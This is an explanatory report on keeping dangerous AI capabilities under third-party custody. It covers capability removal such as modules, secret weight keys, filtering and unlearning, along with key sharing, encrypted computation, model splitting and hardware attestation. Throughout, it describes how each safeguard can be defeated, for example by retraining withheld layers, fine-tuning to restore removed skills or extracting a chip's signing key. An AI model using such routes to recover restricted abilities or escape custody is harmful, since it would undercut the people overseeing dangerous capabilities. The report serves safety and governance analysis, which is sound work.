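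The same results show that the custodian's step takes little work. Roland and colleagues trained their virology adapter on about 80 million tokens, roughly half a percent of the whole run, and half of those tokens were general text. A developer with the filtered model and the right papers could train such an adapter itself. The custodian would therefore have to guard the specialised text as closely as the module, but the virology papers in the experiment came from an online repository of biomedical literature. Custody of a module would therefore work best for knowledge that is already scarce.

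### A secret key inside a published model

GRAM keeps dangerous weights out of the file that other people receive. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing the whole file but making one of the model's abilities depend on a secret. In some earlier systems the secret was a password in the user's request, which was weak protection because an attacker could recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples.

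In the new method, called a tiered language model, the key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5 percent of the weights. The instructions swap groups of weights between layers without changing their values. Anyone who downloads the model can run the public version, and applying the key first turns it into a more capable version.

Shuffling the weights of an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The training has two stages:

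1. *Both arrangements learn from public text.* The movable 5 percent of the weights receive corrections only when the model runs in its keyed arrangement. The other 95 percent receive corrections from both arrangements. The public version cannot adjust the movable weights to suit itself, so it learns to rely on the rest.
2. *The keyed arrangement learns the private ability.* The developer freezes the 95 percent and trains only the movable weights, in their keyed positions, on private data. A penalty applies whenever these changes alter the public version's predictions.

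El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. Models that small have no dangerous skills to hide, so the researchers used harmless skills instead. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish from four billion tokens, while the public version did not improve at Spanish and got no worse at English. In a second test, the keyed version learned to follow instructions and won more than 85 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, against about 15 percent for the public version. In a third test, the keyed version of the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public version could not recall any of them.

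The method requires little extra computation, and its keys are small. If the keyed arrangement takes part in only one training step in 20, training needs about 5 percent more computation. The public version also needed about 6 percent more steps to match an ordinary model. The key for the 650-million-parameter model takes up about 13 kilobytes. The researchers calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters would need a key of about 266 kilobytes, some 7,000 times smaller than an adapter for the same purpose.

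Two of the attacks failed. In one, an imagined attacker had half of the biographies and used them to fine-tune the public version for 100 passes. The model learned that half but recalled none of the other half. In the second, the attacker knew part of the key but could not recover the hidden facts until it had more than 90 percent of the key.

The biography test is weaker evidence about dangerous skills than about secrets. The biographies were invented separately, so knowing 200 of them doesn't help an attacker guess the rest. But an attacker can learn a skill from fresh examples without recovering anything hidden in the file. In the experiment, the public version memorised the half it was given as quickly as a model with nothing hidden in it. The method could therefore protect a list of unpublished software flaws better than it protects the ability to find such flaws.

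El Feghali and colleagues also found that a simple check of the weights' sizes identified the movable ones with moderate accuracy, though it did not reveal how to rearrange them. They offer no mathematical proof of security, and they did not try a systematic search for the key.

A custodian could hold such a key much more easily than a model, but a leak of the key would be far more dangerous, because everyone who had downloaded the model would already have the dangerous ability in scrambled form. Publishing the key, a few hundred kilobytes, would unlock every copy, and nobody could recall them. Encrypting a withheld module avoids this problem as long as the encrypted file also stays private. It would be difficult from the beginning to ensure that only the custodian had the key, since the training program uses it throughout the run. Either the custodian would have to run the training or the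 developer would have to prove that it had kept no copy.

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is the simplest way to keep an ability out of a model, and Roland and colleagues treat it as the standard for other methods to match. A model that was never trained on the dangerous text has no knowledge of it for anyone to recover. Filtering also suits custody, because the developer can keep the filtered model while the custodian holds an unfiltered one for approved users. The drawback is the cost of training a frontier model more than once. Anthropic has filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data in earlier research, and it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run yields one model with one fixed set of abilities.

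Filtering also depends on good labels. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. The filtering method treated all unlabelled text as general, so the model still learned the restricted subjects and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM used unlabelled text to train the general weights and all the modules together, and after the team deleted the modules, the model scored 0.60 on those subjects. The team thinks that a module that has begun to specialise in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from further virology text, labelled or not, but they have not tested this directly. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM than with filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

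This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. But the missing labels in the experiment were spread evenly across the data. Real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in ordinary language. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a model that has already been trained. It would suit custody of existing models, since it is too late to train those with modules. The custodian would take the original and the developer would keep the edited copy. This only makes sense if the edit removes the ability, and the evidence that it does is poor.

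*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method meant to make the edit more precise. The method pairs each hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field, for example by matching a request to exploit a flaw with a request to check a repair. It runs the harmless requests through the model and records the main patterns of internal activity they produce. It then changes weights in the last quarter of the model's layers, but only in ways that leave those patterns unchanged. One version uses further training to make the model worse at predicting hacking texts, and the other calculates the weight changes in a single step.

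Ronchetti tested both on four open-weight models with three to four billion parameters. The best result came from the training version on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which went from complying with 22.5 percent of hazardous requests to 3.9 percent and still answered every harmless one. But its score on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent, where guessing would give 25. The model refused more often but kept nearly all of its knowledge. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused anything beforehand, did not start refusing afterwards.

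Only one of the four models, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, lost much hacking knowledge under the training version. Its score on the same questions fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 52.4 to 32.3 percent. Ronchetti found that whenever hazardous knowledge dropped substantially, general knowledge dropped with it. Under custody, the developer would be left with a model that either kept most of its hazardous knowledge or lost general knowledge as well.

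The paper also reports that 100 steps of retraining on hacking texts did not restore Qwen's lost knowledge. Since the model had lost only about one percentage point, there was very little to restore, and the test provides almost no evidence of how well a larger removal would withstand retraining.

| Method | What a custodian could hold | Cost of training | Result of retraining attacks | Largest model tested |
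|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | An unfiltered model, or the removed text | A full run for each version | Resisted a small attack | 5 billion parameters |
| GRAM | The dangerous modules | One run for all versions | Resisted about as well as filtering | 5 billion |
| Adapters on a filtered model | The adapters and the text that trained them | One run for all versions | Resisted about as well as filtering | 5 billion |
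| Secret key | The key | One run, about 5% longer | Hidden facts stayed hidden; learning a skill afresh untested | 650 million |
| Boundary unlearning | The original model | A short edit after training | No recovery, but little had gone | 4 billion |

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest known case of removing a dangerous skill during training involved no custodian. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in a launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, part of the post frankly describes how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new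 Kimi model*).

Moonshot had found hacking material in two stages of its training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, which comes between the main training and the final refinements. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed the material from both stages and kept general programming. On an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the resulting model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0 percent, while a similar model trained without these precautions scored 90.5 percent. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

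K3.1 Pro failed 19 percent of the test, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5 percent. But the unfiltered model had scored 57.5 points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material it found.

There are at least three possible explanations, and the scores do not show which is right. Programming skill may carry over to hacking, the filter may have missed relevant material, or the knowledge may have come from the main training, which the filtering did not cover. Maier infers from the similar sizes of the two models that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the new training could build on whatever the base model had already learned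 about hacking.

The case is relevant to custody mainly because it shows how incomplete such a removal can be at full scale. Moonshot itself trained the more capable, unfiltered version for comparison, so filtering limits what users of the published weights receive, but it does not limit Moonshot. Under a custody arrangement, a third party would hold the unfiltered version, and the developer could not return to it.

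### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers two variants of its newest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. If their weights differ, they would be a commercial example of the kind of division a custodian needs, but they may instead have the same weights behind different safeguards. As of July 2026, Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will, so a GRAM module is not the difference between them.

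Anthropic usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Both safeguards leave the model's underlying knowledge in place. If Fable and Mythos differed only in such safeguards, anyone who obtained Fable's weights would also have Mythos's capabilities, so a custodian would need to hold both models. If the weights themselves differed, a custodian could take Mythos and leave Fable with the developer.

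### Abilities that may not come apart

Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method could separate them. The domains they studied were fairly easy to mark off. Virology papers use words that rarely appear elsewhere, and deleting the virology module increased the model's errors mostly on terms such as "latency" and "viral". Breaking into a computer network has no such vocabulary and draws on programming, patience and the ability to work through a long plan.

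Kimi K3 offers some evidence that hacking ability can at least lag behind general ability. The US standards agency NIST tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. If Fable's safeguards blocked advanced hacking requests, a model trained on its outputs would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. But the gap did not last, as one further round of training took the Kimi models from 33 to 81 percent on Moonshot's own test.

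A model can also acquire missing knowledge after its release. Its user may paste many virology papers into a request, or a capable enough model may work out what it was never taught. Roland and colleagues reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* that removing the knowledge still makes misuse require more resources, and that a developer who hosts the model can watch for such requests. This monitoring does not help once the weights are public or stolen.

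A determined attacker could fine-tune a model on more than the half a million tokens used in the GRAM experiments. A better test is to try to make the model as dangerous as possible before handing it over. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it on biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI compared the result with other models, so the test does not show how much of a removed ability such training can restore. A custodian could use the same procedure to find out how dangerous the developer's share of a divided model could become.

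The ability to do AI research is probably the hardest to separate from the rest of a model, and it is the one that the proposed speed limits on self-improving AI are meant to control. It consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiment design, which are also what most customers pay for. GRAM's code module held only Lisp, which the researchers chose because it is rare, and every version of the model kept the common programming languages. Neither the GRAM team nor El Feghali and colleagues tried to separate AI research from the rest of programming. A developer might be able to withhold a narrow part of it, such as unpublished training methods, by keeping documents about them out of the general data. But a model that is good at ordinary programming and mathematics could still help build its successor. To prevent that, a custodian would have to control the use of the whole model or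 the chips it runs on.

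## Dividing a model so that no one can run it alone

Even if nobody can remove a dangerous ability from a model, several parties can share control of the whole model so that none can run it without the others. They can divide the key to an encrypted file, the calculations, the layers, or a small set of important weights. Dividing a key adds almost no overhead, but it protects the weights only in storage. The methods that also protect a running model either slow it down a thousandfold or more, or work only while retraining the missing part is too expensive.

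### Sharing a key among three holders

Threshold secret sharing turns a secret number into several shares. A chosen number of shares is enough to recover the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

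*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so every result lies between 0 and 10. The secret is the value of the line at *x* = 0, and each holder receives the line's value at another point.

| Holder | *x* | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| Custodian | 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| Government | 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

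The developer and the custodian can recover the secret from 10 and 2. The slope between their points is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from the developer's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The custodian and the government find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from the custodian's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

The developer alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Every slope was equally likely, so every secret remains equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. For a threshold of three shares, the line becomes a curve with an *x*<sup>2</sup> term, which takes three points to determine.

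A real encryption key is a number of up to 78 digits, so the scheme uses a larger prime number in place of 11. Each share is about 32 bytes long, however big the encrypted file is. The developer would encrypt the weights, hand out the shares, and destroy the whole key and every readable copy of the weights. After that, anyone could store the encrypted file safely, including the developer.

The choice of threshold determines who can overrule whom. If any two of the three shares are enough, the developer and the government can unlock the model against the custodian's wishes. If all three are required, each holder has a veto, but losing one share locks the model permanently. A different division gives only the custodian a veto. If the key is 7, the custodian holds a random number, say 4, and the other two each hold the difference, 3. The custodian and either of the others can add their numbers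 to get 7, but the developer and the government hold the same number and learn nothing by comparing. Under any of these schemes, the holders may not be independent of each other. A government that can give orders to a custodian on its own territory in effect holds two shares.

As with the secret key in a published model, whoever creates the key could keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place before encryption. The developer could still have kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from training. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a related plan to distribute encrypted parts of a model's weights.

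### Why a shared key is not enough

Chips cannot normally calculate with encrypted weights. To run the model, two holders send their shares of the key to a machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights into its memory. Whoever operates the machine may then be able to copy the decrypted weights and run the model without the key. If a custodian approves even one test run on the developer's own computers, the developer could regain permanent use of the model.

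The remedy with the least overhead is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip shielded from the machine's operator. This slows computation by less than 7 percent, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), but the holders have to trust the hardware. Two cryptographic methods avoid decrypting the weights at all.

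### Calculating with shares

In secure multi-party computation, each holder has a share of every weight, rather than of a key, and calculates with those shares. Suppose a second number, 2, is shared using the line 2 + 5*x*, which gives the three holders 7, 1 and 6 modulo 11. Each holder adds its share of this number to its share of the first number, 7. Modulo 11, the results are 6, 3 and 0. Any two of these are enough to recover 9, the sum of 7 and 2, though no holder saw either number.

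Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve, which takes three points to determine, so the holders must exchange messages to get back to a line. Practical systems often use other kinds of shares, but the holders still have to exchange data. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that most of the overhead comes from steps that are easy on an ordinary chip, such as turning a model's scores into probabilities. Each such step can take many rounds of messages.

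Custody requires the weights to exist only as shares, and many of these systems don't meet that requirement. *SecMoE* (2026) describes the usual two-party setting, in which a server holds the weights and a client holds a private question. The client learns nothing about the weights, as *From Models to Services* (2026) notes, but the server has the whole model. A three-party system called PUMA comes closer to what custody requires, because each of its three servers can hold shares of both the weights and the question.

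### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is also encrypted. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each multiplication reduces the number of further multiplications the machine can do, so it must regularly carry out a computationally intensive refresh called bootstrapping. The schemes that researchers use for language models can only add and multiply, so programmers must replace every other function with an approximation.

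In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. This took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. Two months later, in *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

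In both systems, the encryption hides the user's question, but the server works with readable weights. Encrypting the weights as well would make the calculation even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Neither team measured this added slowdown. Custody would also require splitting the decryption key among several holders, because anyone with the whole key could decrypt the weights. The holders would have to decrypt each answer jointly, which would at least give them a say over every use.

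### What cryptographic protection costs

Das and colleagues collected results from 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 and projected how four of them would perform on larger models. The table gives the time to produce one token. An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds.

| System | Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters (measured) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
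|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with a dealer that prepares random data beforehand | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties with shares | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, with both cryptographic methods | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption | 52 seconds in batches of 32; about 28 minutes singly | 8 minutes in batches; 4 hours singly | 44 minutes in batches; 23 hours singly |

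At PUMA's projected speed, a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than nine days to write a 500-token answer. *From Models to Services* gives a slower speed for PUMA's smaller model, about five minutes per token. The figure in the table leaves out the time needed to read the question.

SIGMA looks much faster, but for each run of a 70-billion-parameter model its dealer would have to deliver about 1.4 terabytes of random data, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026) needs about a quarter less time and data than SIGMA. On BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about a third of a billion parameters, it took 3.0 seconds instead of 4.0 and needed 37 gigabytes of prepared data instead of 49.

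The largest model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger. The two homomorphic results show that speeds are improving, but it is hard to say how quickly because published results are rarely comparable. Das and colleagues looked at 62 systems and found only one pair, out of 1,891 possible pairs, whose published results could be compared directly.

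The security assumptions are a further problem for custody. In 55 of the 62 systems, the designers assume that every party follows the rules, though it may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Only four are built to withstand a party that cheats. Rival states would hardly trust each other to follow the rules. The three-party systems also depend on the holders not colluding, since two of them can usually pool their shares to rebuild the weights.

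Training would be far slower than answering questions. At the speed of the eight chips used by You and colleagues, processing a trillion tokens would take about 6,300 years, not counting the time to update the weights. Many more chips could share the work, but developers train frontier models on many trillions of tokens. For now, these methods might suit a custodian that wants a few answers from a small model, but not one that has to test or train a large model.

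### Giving each party some of the layers

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed a much cheaper method. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, wanted two or more parties to train a model together so that each had to consent to every use and every training step. In their example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest:

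1. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the output to Bob.
2. Bob runs it through his layers and measures the error.
3. Bob works out the corrections for his layers, and sends back what Alice needs to correct hers.

Each party can stop the process by refusing to take part. The calculations are the same as in ordinary training, so the only extra cost is sending data between the two. But each party's weights are readable to that party, and nothing prevents it from training a replacement for the missing layers. Martic and colleagues therefore asked how much that would cost someone who had all the training data and every layer but one. Their measure is

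hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ cost of reaching it the first time

A hardness of 1 means that the layers in hand save the attacker nothing.

They trained five models, wiped one part of each at a time, and retrained it. Two of the models, AlexNet and ResNet-50, classified photographs. The other three learned by trial and error, two on Atari games and one on a set of 3D tasks called DeepMind Lab.

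| Model | Task | Hardness for full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Photographs | About 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | About 0.35 |
| A3C | Atari | 0.11 to 0.66, depending on the layer |
| Rainbow | Atari | About 0.7, or 0.4 to 0.5 with the trained model's saved experience |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | About 0.4 to 0.5 |

Partial recovery of the image classifiers took much less effort. Regaining 80 percent of the original improvement took 8 to 22 percent of the original effort for AlexNet, and only 1 to 8 percent for ResNet-50. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than the number of missing weights, which made little difference, so a custodian would not gain much security by choosing the biggest layer.

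Martic and colleagues stress that these figures are upper limits, because they tried only a few ways of retraining. The 40 percent figure looks especially uncertain. When they retrained the image models, they switched to smaller adjustments earlier than in the original training. Full recovery then took about the same amount of retraining whichever layer was missing, which suggests that this schedule affected the result as much as the loss of the layer did.

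Even if the 40 percent figure is correct, dividing the model would protect against a thief better than against the developer. A thief who stole one party's layers would face a large bill. The developer already has what it needs to retrain the model and could afford another 40 percent. It would then have a model it could run without anyone else's consent.

### Layers that keep changing

A later paper, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), deals with an attacker who collects a model's layers one at a time. Many volunteers train the model, each holding a few layers. The commercial aim is to let the volunteers share the income from the model. They can do that only if none of them can leave with a copy, but a volunteer who kept rejoining under new names might eventually collect every layer.

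Their solution is to alter neighbouring layers in ways that cancel out. If *V* is the last set of weights in one layer and *U* the first set in the next, the holders pick a random matrix *T* and replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*. The product is unchanged:

(*VT*)(*T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*) = *VU*

With single numbers, weights of 6 and 5 might become 12 and 2.5, whose product is still 30. A thief who took the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would get a product of 15. After the change, the holders delete *T*, and they later repeat the step with a new one.

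Long and colleagues found that 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the behaviour of two models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters. One change every 30 seconds slowed the models by about 3 percent, and regular changes during training increased training time by 1.6 percent. A model assembled from layers taken at different moments performed no better than an untrained one. Retraining it to a moderate standard took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch.

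This falls short of the goal in an earlier proposal, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), that extracting the model should cost more than training it from scratch. The tests also simulated all participants on one machine and assumed that most were honest.

The changing layers would still help against thieves in a custody arrangement with two or three holders, where rejoining under false names is not the main danger. Someone who broke into the developer's data centre in March and the custodian's in June would have two halves that would not work together. The method would not stop the holders from combining their current layers. It also makes a model harder to inspect or switch off, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, so a custodian would need an agreed way to test the assembled model.

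Splitting a model also exposes the data that passes between the holders. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) examines how much private text an eavesdropper can reconstruct from this data when a twelve-layer model is split after the sixth layer. A custodian that ran half of a commercial model might therefore be able to read customers' requests.

### Using a few weights as the key

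A custodian could also withhold a small number of weights that the model cannot work without. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method that ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the top 5 percent as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the distributed copy. Restoring those weights makes the model work again. The locked copy is meant to be useless, whereas the secret-key method of El Feghali and colleagues leaves a useful public version.

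Without the key, one model's accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image fell from 81.4 percent to 1.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The accuracy of a text classifier with four categories fell from 87.2 percent to 25.3 percent.

Earlier locks of this kind failed when someone fine-tuned the locked model for a new task. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, three of these locks let an unauthorised user reach 76 to 93 percent accuracy on the new tasks. The new method confines the owner's updates to the key weights, so the updated model is still useless without them.

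The researchers then gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20 percent of the training data.

| Test | Accuracy with the key | Best accuracy of the attacker | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.6% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 91.3% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 88.9% | 6.1% | 1% |

This protects well against a customer or thief with little data, but there is only weak evidence that it would stop a developer, which would have all the data. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that cracking a locked network could take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker only needs new weights that work about as well as the originals. The attackers in Martic and colleagues' study had all the data and replaced whole layers for less than the cost of a full training run. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text,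 and they note that the abilities of such models may be spread more widely across their weights.

For stored weights, this kind of key has little advantage over ordinary encryption. A key containing five percent of Kimi K3's file would be about 78 gigabytes, while an encryption key is 32 bytes, and the other 95 percent of the file would remain readable. The weights in the key also have to go back into the model before it can run, so they need the same protection during use as any other weights. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping them in a trusted execution environment, and leave sharing such a key among several holders to future work.

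### How the methods compare

| Method | What each holder sees | Extra cost | What defeats it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key shares, two of three | A random-looking number; the machine's operator may see all the weights once they are unlocked | Almost none | Two holders, or the operator after one unlocking | Protects stored copies only |
| Multi-party computation, three parties | Random-looking shares of the weights | Thousands of times slower or worse | Usually two holders | Possible in principle, far too slow for large models |
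| Homomorphic encryption with a shared key | Encrypted weights | Thousands of times slower, and more if the weights are encrypted | Enough holders to rebuild the key | Possible in principle, far too slow for large models |
| Model splitting | Its own layers and the data passing through them | Mainly communication | All holders together, or one that retrains the rest | Yes |
| Splitting with changing layers | Its own layers, in a form that keeps changing | About 3% in use and 1.6% in training | All holders at the same moment, or retraining | Yes, in simulations of small models |
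| Parameter key | Developer: most of the weights; custodian: the rest | Almost none | Both holders together, the operator after unlocking, or retraining | Fine-tuning only |

A custodian could combine the methods that need less computation. It could run half the layers in its own data centre, regularly alter both halves of the model together, and store the halves under separate shared keys. The model would run at close to normal speed, and the custodian would take part in every use and could refuse any of them. The developer could still train a replacement for the custodian's half unless the custodian also controlled the developer's access to chips.

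## Locking weights to approved hardware

A custodian can keep control of encrypted weights after unlocking them by releasing the key only to a chip that shields the weights from the machine's operator and can show which program it is running. Companies already sell such chips. Two stronger designs are still proposals: chips that encrypt weights as training produces them, and sealed devices that do nothing except run a model.

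### How a chip shields a running model

A trusted execution environment protects weights while a chip is using them. The chip encrypts the protected program's memory, keeps the operator's own software out, and restricts how data can enter or leave. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 specialists, lists versions from Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It notes that current work mostly protects models that are answering requests and does less for models in training.

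Shielding prevents a custodian in another building from seeing which program is inside. Attestation gives the custodian signed evidence of what that program is. The hardware first computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the measurement with its own secret key, and certificates from the chip's maker let the custodian check that the signature came from a genuine chip. In the system described in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to the start-up software, the drivers or the program that runs the model changes the measurement. Someone must then approve the new measurement before the program can get its keys again.

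A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the custodian approves software that can export weights, the chip will attest to that software and the export function will still work. A custodian therefore has to review the code before approving it and again after every update. Gekker and colleagues add that chip makers have no common standard for attestation, so a custodian that accepts several makes of chip has to understand several kinds of evidence.

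### A key release, step by step

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest shows how the parts fit together. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the hardware evidence required. Both the model's builder and a custodian sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

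1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The program supplies signed evidence from the processor. The evidence covers the challenge, the measurement of the running program, and a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this program can read. If the policy requires it, the AI chip supplies evidence too.
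3. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to certificates it trusts, that nobody has revoked them, that the challenge is fresh, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the shielded memory and begins to answer requests.

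The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing evidence recorded earlier. The temporary key protects against an impostor who forwards fresh evidence from a genuine machine, because only the genuine machine can decrypt the reply.

The permission also expires unless the program renews it at set intervals. If the program misses a renewal, it must stop answering and erase the key, so a custodian would keep some of the leverage that a supplier of reactor fuel has. But the user's machine has to carry out the erasure, and Siddique warns that software recording that it has stopped does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

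### Whoever runs the broker is the custodian

Anyone can write a lenient policy and sign it, so the broker must ignore policies that arrive with a request, even if their signatures are valid, and use only a manifest that its operator has chosen in advance. The operator could choose a different manifest or switch the broker off, so in practice whoever runs the broker and writes its policy is the custodian, regardless of what a contract calls them.

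Different parties can hold these two powers. In the design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's provider writes the policy and a key-management authority applies it. Such an authority could refuse to release a key, but if the provider can rewrite the policy on its own, the authority is closer to an agent than a custodian. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changes to the broker's settings can also alter the decision to release a key, and it gives control of those settings to a software supplier and the operator of the machines.

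Siddique told Help Net Security, "WCM protects the model from the customer." To protect the public from the builder, an outside party would have to run the broker and be able to veto every policy change. The builder would also have to give up its own readable copy of the model, and a successful key release doesn't show that it has. If several outside parties needed a veto, each could hold a key share.

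### What OPAQUE ran and what the public tests cover

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders check that the software they receive matches the published code.

The public can run 91 tests, which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and records of which models derive from which. All 91 pass, but they use synthetic evidence with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program as one ordinary process. It releases a placeholder key and contains no weights.

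Siddique ran a similar example for the Agentic AI Foundation article. A request with the approved measurement received the key. A second request, with a measurement representing altered software, did not, because that measurement was not on the list. Such tests can find mistakes in the release rules, but they don't show whether a chip keeps weights secret. The evidence for that is OPAQUE's own account of its hardware runs. Siddique describes the 91 tests as a self-test, not an independent certification. The format has not reached version 1.0, so its rules may change.

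### Physical attacks on the chip

People with physical access to a chip can sometimes extract the secret key it uses to sign attestations. They could then sign false evidence on an ordinary computer, and the broker would send them the key to the weights. The signature would be valid, so the broker could not detect the fraud. No one would revoke the stolen key until the theft was discovered, and by then the weights might have been stolen too. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers users to the published research on such attacks.

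The weakness is especially serious for third-party custody, because the party the lock is meant to restrain may own the building where the chips are kept. A customer that rents a model has a contract and a reputation to lose, but a state that wants a rival's model, or a developer that wants its own model back, could take as long as it needed to dismantle a chip.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware for international AI agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a model, while breaking a limit on training would take many. They suggest testing one finished device in every thousand, which gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. At that rate, the chance of catching a single compromised device is 0.1 percent. Random inspection is therefore a much better defence against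 secret training than against theft of weights.

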